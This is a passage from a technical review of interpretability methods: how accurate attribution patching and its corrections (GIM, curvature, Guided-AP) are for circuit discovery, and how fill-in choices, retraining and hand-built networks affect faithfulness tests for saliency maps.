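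Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in the main score. It has no upper limit, because a circuit can favor the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, and this excess can hide poor results at other circuit sizes. It also gives most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random order gets about 0.25, because the largest circuit is the whole model. Their learned ordering led the official leaderboard with 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The leaderboard uses hidden test data, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the table.

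Edin and colleagues removed GIM's three changes one at a time to see which of them matter. They did this for scores on input tokens, which take less computation than scores on edges. The table shows their results on the two text measures described in the first section, averaged over six datasets and five models.

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
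| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant LayerNorm denominators | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Removing the softmax change, which is the new part of GIM, made little difference. Comprehensiveness fell in 17 of the 30 combinations but rose in nine, so most of GIM's advantage on input tokens seems to come from the two older rules. Edin and colleagues expect these findings to carry over to circuits because the backward pass is the same, but that doesn't show how much the softmax change contributed to the 2.13.

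### Curvature in the rest of the network

Even when attention causes no trouble, a linear estimate can be wrong because the network downstream is curved. *When Attribution Patching Lies* expresses the effect of a patch as a Taylor series. If patching changes an activation from a to a + δ, the output measure M changes by

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the patched activation. The second term therefore measures how much the slope changes along the patch. The remainder grows with the cube of the patch size, so it is small for small patches.

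A program can compute the Hessian-vector product Hδ without computing the whole Hessian, by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. This needs one extra backward pass, and on Pythia-410M the whole calculation took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function (the local curvature) is easier to calculate than the curvature of the full network, but it is a poor substitute. In three families of models, the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

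The second-order term also provides a warning sign, which the paper calls the reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

A score near zero means the correction is small compared with the estimate. At a score of 1, the correction either doubles the estimate or cancels it completely.

For example, M(a) = 1 − e^(−a) has slope 1 and second derivative −1 at a = 0, so the first-order estimate for a patch of size δ is δ and the second-order correction is −½δ².

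| | δ = 1 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Attribution patching | 1 | 3 |
| With second-order correction | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| With correction in five steps | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Reliability score | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For the small patch, the correction cuts the error from 0.37 to 0.13. For the large one, it overshoots so far that the estimate has the wrong sign. The multi-step version avoids this by dividing the patch into K equal steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at the start of each. In theory, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

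The saturated attention head is harder to correct because both the slope and the curvature are tiny at −6. One correction raises the estimate from 0.02 to only 0.10, while the true effect is 0.878. Five steps give 0.92. The reliability score is about 4, so it would flag this head even though a single correction hardly helps.

### How much the curvature correction helps

*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested the correction on attention heads. In the name task, a model must work out who receives something, and the other prompt swaps a name. In the factual task, the other prompt has a random token in place of one word. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

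| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, as with the large patch in the example, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error, but smaller steps bring the error below its original level.

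The factual results are harder to explain. The paper also applied Integrated Gradients to one head at a time, moving only that head's activation along the path. Because Integrated Gradients is complete, this gives the exact effect of the patch if the steps are small enough. Yet on Gemma-2-2B's factual task, ten steps left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction did. More steps didn't help on Pythia-410M's name task either, where the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. More steps should reduce error caused by curvature along the path, so part of the remaining error may have another cause, such as a difference between the patch used for the ground truth and the path used for the estimates.

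Applying Integrated Gradients to each head separately also takes a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and the paper estimates about 25 GPU-days per task. The curvature correction takes less computation because, according to the paper's appendix, one Hessian-vector product provides the corrections for all components.

This shortcut changes what the correction measures. If every component changes at once, component i's share of the product is δᵢ · Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes its interactions with all the others. The correction for patching component i alone uses only δᵢ · Hᵢᵢδᵢ.

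The reliability score can save computation by identifying which estimates need correcting. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of all components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Correcting the rest wastes some computation but does no other harm. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

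One GPT-2 attention head that helps detect repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a search for the top 20 heads would miss it. Correcting the estimate raises it to 0.404 and moves the head to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it in advance.

### Learning the error from a few exact patches

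Patching a component exactly shows both its true effect and the error in its estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses that error to improve the estimates for other components. The method, Guided-AP, relies on many components' errors having the same sign on the same prompt.

For each layer, Guided-AP patches 256 components exactly. It picks some at random from across the whole range of estimates, and the rest are the components with the largest estimates. It then adds the median error of the random sample to every estimate it hasn't checked. The median works better than the mean because a few components have huge errors. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.20, and adding 0.20 would make most of the other estimates less accurate.

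On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be random, because using the median error of the components with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings. The errors of those components aren't typical of the rest.

The practical gain for finding the most important neurons is smaller than these percentages suggest. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, and adding the same number to every unchecked estimate leaves their order unchanged, apart from changes of sign.

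The time saved also varies by task. On the name task, exact patching alone took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect. On a subject-verb agreement task, exact patching reached that target faster than Guided-AP. On factual prompts, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%. On 30 groups of Gemma prompts, Guided-AP was more accurate than the tested versions of the curvature correction.

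A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this cut the error on factual prompts by 75–79%. But on the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because its exact measurements came mainly from places where the estimates were large, so the errors it learned weren't representative.

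### Single effects and joint effects

GIM beats plain attribution patching by a wide margin on the circuit benchmark, but *When Attribution Patching Lies* found it less accurate on 12 of 13 tests with single heads. On GPT-2's name task, for instance, GIM's error was 54.7%, against 18.1% for attribution patching. GIM also found fewer of the heads with the largest true effects in 17 of 18 comparisons, so different scaling doesn't explain its lower accuracy.

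The single-head test replaces one head and leaves everything else in place, including any backup that can do the same job. The benchmark replaces the activations on many edges at once, so an edge and its backups can be lost together. GIM deliberately raises the gradient for redundant attention scores, which is an error when the test changes one component but an advantage when it changes many.

The curvature correction makes the contrast clearer. The first column below averages the 13 single-head tests. The second averages the five benchmark settings where both papers report almost identical EAP results. It excludes a sixth setting, where they report EAP scores of 1.08 and 1.43.

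| Method | Error on single heads (lower is better) | Benchmark score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching / EAP | 35.9% | 1.0 |
| Five-step curvature correction | 25.2% | 1.9 |
| GIM | 49.9% | 2.6 |

GIM is the best of the three at finding circuits, although it is the worst at predicting single effects. Exact patching of one edge at a time, which has no estimation error, supports the same explanation. On the benchmark, it scored 2.30 with GPT-2, slightly above GIM's 2.24, but only 1.21 and 0.85 on two tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B, where GIM scored 2.02 and 2.47. GIM's lead on those two tasks therefore can't come from more accurate estimates of single effects.

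Redundant attention scores probably don't fully explain GIM's poor single-head results. Halving the gradient through a product is right when a change affects both factors, but one head may affect only the query. If the key is 15 and the query is 12, with 3 of the 12 coming from the head, removing the head lowers the query-key product by 45. Plain attribution patching gives 45, while halving gives 22.5. Edin and colleagues call halving an oversimplification for individual components.

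However, in one test in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That test appears to cover all heads, not just the five with the largest effects, so GIM may be more accurate for typical heads but less accurate for the most important ones.

The joint effect of several components can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used EAP-IG to study why language models express high confidence in wrong answers. They gave a model either its own wrong answer or the correct one, asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99, and measured how strongly its output favored high numbers over low ones. For Qwen2.5-3B on one dataset, replacing the top ten components one at a time gave reductions in this measure that added up to about 20.3, while replacing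 all ten together reduced it by only 8.5.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components share pathways. If several components pass the same signal along a chain, removing any one of them interrupts it, so the sum of their individual effects counts the same loss several times. In self-repair, by contrast, each individual effect is small because another position takes over. Researchers therefore can't infer the size of the joint effect from the individual effects alone.

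In Llama-3.2-3B, several early MLP blocks ranked among EAP-IG's top ten but had no effect when Zhao and colleagues replaced their activations one block at a time. They interpret these blocks as relays that don't drive the behaviour on their own. However, they replaced activations only at the last position of the prompt. The blocks may instead act at the position of the answer, where the two prompts differ, in which case the experiment would have missed their effect.

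## Whether a cleaner map is a more faithful one

Researchers can check an attribution for one attention head by patching that head, although a method that estimates single effects badly can still be good at finding circuits. Attributions for pixels are harder to check because removing a pixel means replacing it with some other value, and the measured effect depends on that value. Most of the evidence that cleaner maps are more faithful comes from tests that replace pixels.

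### The value that replaces a missing pixel

Take a linear model of two pixels, y = 2x₁ + 4x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, so that y = 6. Image classifiers usually receive rescaled pixel values, in which 0 is an average grey and black is about −2. The input gradient is (2, 4), which ranks x₂ first. Input × gradient is (4, 2), which ranks x₁ first. A deletion test replaces the top-ranked pixel and favours the map that lowers y more:

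| Fill-in value | y after replacing x₁ (input × gradient's choice) | y after replacing x₂ (gradient's choice) | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (0) | 2 | 4 | Input × gradient |
| Black (−2) | −2 | −4 | Input gradient |

The model and the maps are the same in both rows. Input × gradient does best when deleted pixels are filled with grey because it measures contributions from a baseline of zero, which is grey here. A deletion test therefore favours methods whose baseline matches the fill. The two often match. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), for instance, Herdt and colleagues filled deleted pixels with the same grey they used as the attribution baseline.

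Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this result. On a linear model with a fill-in of zero, the best possible deletion score goes to input × gradient, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output. If the test adds random noise to a pixel instead of replacing it, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. (Their noise only brightens pixels, so the lowest gradients should seemingly go first, but either way the pixel's original value no longer matters.)

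Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a trained ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the deletion ranking again changed greatly with the fill-in. When Møller and colleagues tried three fill-ins with three methods on ConvNeXt, the order of the methods stayed the same, but their own method, Ra-NEM, led RISE by 0.199 with zeros and by only 0.063 with blur.

### Images the network never trained on

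When Picard and colleagues varied the fill-in, insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings, but probably for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still very unlike the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score accumulated while they still resembled it. Insertion starts from an image that contains only the fill-in, so the map that makes the picture recognisable in the fewest steps scores best.

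No standard fill-in solved the problem. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images. The network also confidently predicted a class for most fill-ins, even when the fill-in was the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose generating a fill-in image for each network, designed to activate none of the features in its second-to-last layer. These images improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

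Deletion has a related weakness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution maps with random masks and found that leaving pixels isolated lowers the class score, regardless of what information the removed pixels carried. A random ranking can therefore do well on this test. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) found deletion uninformative in most cases on a ResNet-18, because most methods did no better than a random mask.

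A steep fall can also mean that the altered pixels fooled the network. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a test that filled in missing pixels from their surroundings. Integrated Gradients lowered the score fastest at first, then stalled. The review connects this pattern to adversarial examples, which the maps from occlusion and LRP did not produce. The pixels that Integrated Gradients chose affected the output, but they weren't necessarily the evidence for the class.

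### Scores that favour smooth or grainy maps

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that pick out important regions sharply tend to score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps tend to score better on insertion because they add useful secondary information early. The paper found this trade-off within a single attribution method by varying the size of the grid used to compute the map. FORGrad's gains came mostly from insertion, which fits this pattern.

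To check their own measures for such a bias, Muzellec and colleagues made 1,000 random maps, each with one smooth blob at a random position. They then made a grainy version of each by scattering the blob's pixels across the image. Neither kind of map contains any information about the network.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity (higher is better) |
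|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random, smooth | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random, grainy | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

Scattering the pixels more than doubled the μFidelity score, to about four fifths of the real gradient's score. μFidelity is the correlation between attributions and drops in output, so a random map should score about zero unless something else, such as the number of pixels removed, affects both. Even the score of 0.140 is therefore suspect.

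The bias helps explain why two standard scores can disagree. In the main ResNet50 comparison, RISE, which makes smooth maps, had the best insertion-minus-deletion score of all the methods (0.41) but the worst μFidelity (0.34). FORGrad's best cut-off frequency for insertion-minus-deletion was also not always its best for μFidelity. The choice of measure therefore partly determines how smooth the best-scoring map will be.

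Muzellec and colleagues see no bias in the insertion-minus-deletion score, but their control suggests a small bias in favour of grainy maps. Scattering raised the score by 0.059. Almost all of that increase came from deletion, where a random grainy map scored close to the real gradient. This bias works against FORGrad, so it cannot explain FORGrad's gains.

### Retraining the classifier

Retraining tests, such as the one by Hooker and colleagues, avoid judging a network on unfamiliar images, but they still depend on the fill-in. A perfect map of a handwritten digit might mark only the white strokes. If the test replaces them with grey, a readable grey digit remains on the black background, and the retrained network can learn to recognise it. A black fill-in would erase the digit. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that fixed fill-in values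 can confound the results. This problem has led researchers to try replacements closer to the training data.

The new network may also use different evidence from the old one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show how this can happen in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a second at the edge, while the other had two round shapes in similar positions. The network classified both images correctly, and it still got every image right when only the edge shape was present, but it was at chance with only the central shape.

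A correct map for this network would highlight the edge shapes. But if a retraining test removed those shapes, the new network could learn to use the central ones and still classify everything correctly, which would make the map look worthless. So when a method scores close to random in a retraining test, as several did for Hooker and colleagues, its maps may still be accurate for the original network.

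### Networks with known contributions

The two-image experiment also shows that researchers can design the data and still not know what a network uses. Zhang and colleagues therefore also set the network's weights by hand. In their main task, an image contains four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the class is the colour with the most pixels. The first layers detect each colour, later layers count its pixels, and a softmax compares the counts. Each pixel of the most common patch colour contributes +1, each pixel of another patch colour contributes −1, and background pixels contribute 0.

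They compared each map with these contributions using the F1 score, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the map highlights. A method failed if it scored below 0.5.

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | True background as baseline | Pass |
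| DeepSHAP (a variant of DeepLIFT) | Ignoring signs | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative contributions alone | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Positive contributions, compared with a smoothed version of the truth | Pass |

The failure with a black baseline is striking because the true background looks almost black, with a value of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

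In a second task, the network counts white pixels, divides the total by 30 and outputs the remainder. LRP, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients recovered the contributions almost perfectly. Their insertion score was 0.975, compared with 0.902 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.883 for Grad-CAM and 0.500 for a random map. Guided Backpropagation also highlighted black pixels inside the patches, although those pixels contribute nothing.

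A faithful map doesn't have to look clean. In these networks, the true contributions are speckled because Zhang and colleagues set each pixel in a patch to the background with a probability of one half. Smoothing a correct map would give credit to pixels that contribute nothing, and Zhang and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's lower precision to this kind of blurring. This doesn't show that the speckle in a trained classifier's map is real, because the objects such a classifier recognizes aren't made of random dots.

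When the contributions are known, researchers can also test the evaluation measures themselves. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by F1 score and by three removal-based measures. One of these, Sensitivity-N, removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the pixels' attributions, much as μFidelity does. One version of the network responds unpredictably to any unfamiliar colour, including the black that replaces removed pixels.

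| Rank correlation with the true ranking | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Network reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Agreement was worse on all three measures when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours. However, with only eight methods, a correlation below about 0.7 is hard to distinguish from chance. The second row also doesn't match the rankings printed in the paper's appendix, which give −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02. Those values would make the measures look even less reliable.

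*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of small hand-made networks, each of which isolates one behaviour. In one, some features add the same amount to every logit, so a correct attribution for the predicted class should ignore them. Another represents shattered gradients, using functions such as ReLU(x − 100), whose slope jumps at x = 100. The benchmark provides no true attributions for this network. By default, it measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, so a map that never changed would get a perfect score. This test can therefore show that a repair makes maps more stable, but not that it makes them more accurate.

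### Training a method on the score

Ra-NEM, which Møller and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a second network to rank the pixels of an image while the classifier stays fixed. Each training step keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, where k is random, and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. The second network learns to choose pixels that keep the probability of the predicted class high. Once trained, it ranks a new image's pixels in a single forward pass.

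Møller and colleagues knew of no earlier method that optimised the insertion or deletion curve directly. *Learn to Rank* (April 2026) also learns an importance ranking. It reports the best overall insertion-minus-deletion scores in its comparison after three refinement steps per image.

Ra-NEM is trained for the score and had the best result on three of four networks, but on VGG16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that the ranking network sometimes focuses on the wrong area because, unlike most of the other methods, it doesn't use the classifier's output again for each new image.

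The training also targets insertion more directly than deletion. Møller and colleagues treat the two curves as equivalent when the fill-in is the same, but their deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. The usual deletion test removes the highest-ranked first, which can give a different result. For example, if either of two headlights is enough to identify a car, a map that ranks one headlight first and the other last does perfectly on insertion but badly on the usual deletion test, because the second headlight stays in the picture until the end.

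Once a method is trained on a score, a high value is mainly evidence that the training worked, and little evidence that the map is faithful in any other sense. Muzellec and colleagues raise a milder form of this concern about older methods such as occlusion, which does much the same thing as a deletion test.

Ra-NEM has some support from other measures. On ResNet50, replacing the top 16.8% of the image was enough on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients, but this is another removal test. Ra-NEM also passed a version of the randomisation test, which is only a minimum requirement. Optimising for a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction is reasonable when that is the goal, but finding the effect of each pixel requires different evidence, because Ra-NEM's scores only rank the pixels.

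### Whether people understand the network better

People tend to prefer cleaner maps, but this preference is weak evidence that the maps help them. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), participants compared ordinary occlusion maps with a version that located objects more accurately and highlighted them more completely. They rated that version much higher for trust (an effect size of 2.01 standard deviations) and for their own understanding (1.70).

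Those ratings measure how the maps made people feel. To find out whether people understood the network, an experimenter would have to ask them to predict its output on new images or identify a feature that causes its mistakes. Muzellec and colleagues cite several user studies when they describe raw gradient maps as hard to interpret, but they tested FORGrad only with automatic scores.

### Whether the noise belongs to the network

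Muzellec and colleagues treat the gradient's high frequencies as uninformative noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that they reflect sharp changes in the function the network has learned, so a map without them describes a smoother function instead. Both views can be correct, for changes of different sizes.

The function f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) is almost a straight line, with a tiny, fast wave on top. Its exact slope at x = 0 is 11, but its average slope over many waves is 1.

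| Change in x | Actual change in f | Predicted by the exact slope | Predicted by the averaged slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 | 0.00001 |
| 0.004 | 0.0047 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The exact slope is right for the smallest change but wrong by a factor of about nine or more for the others. In an ordinary digital image with values from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to a pixel is about 0.004. So the wave in this function is real, but the exact slope would poorly predict the effect of any change that such an image can undergo.

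The same choice affects infidelity, a measure that *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change, over a chosen set of input changes. It favours the exact slope when the input changes are tiny and the averaged slope when they are large. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons matter, and that the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. For example, a lender who must list the main reasons for refusing a loan has to justify a different test from a researcher looking for adversarial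 pixels.

For trained networks, the best evidence that some noise is a fault comes from the free directions in DNA inputs and from shared logit functions. In both cases, part of the gradient cannot affect any valid prediction. Muzellec and colleagues also found that filtering barely worsened the gradient's predictions, which supports the same conclusion, but only for the kinds of input change they tested.

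On the other side, Herdt and colleagues' backward hook worsened deletion scores without altering the network, which suggests that the grid it removed partly reflected what the network computes. Changing the network can also clean the exact gradient, as Mehrpanah and colleagues did by smoothing the ReLU during training. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* argues that adversarial training can make gradients both more stable and more faithful. These results suggest that backpropagation isn't the only source of the noise, because if it were, changing the function that the network computes shouldn't help.

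Mehrpanah and colleagues also try to measure how much faithfulness a map loses when it is smoothed. Their "explanation gap" is the squared difference between the gradient of the original network and that of its smoother substitute. The substitute is usually only implicit, so they estimate the gap from the change in the map's expected frequency, which measures how grainy it is. For ordinary ReLU networks on Imagenette, SmoothGrad reduced the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, an estimated gap of 0.104. Grad-CAM's estimated gap was similar, at 0.097.

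These numbers cannot settle the dispute, because defining the plain gradient's gap as zero presupposes that the plain gradient is the right explanation. The estimate can also miss serious errors. Flipping a map left to right would move every attribution to the wrong place without changing the map's expected frequency, so the estimated gap would be zero.

The comparison is more useful for networks trained with the rounded ReLU. Their plain gradient already had an expected frequency of 0.202, and SmoothGrad lowered it only to 0.196. Smoothing the map matters much less for these networks because there is so little grain to remove.
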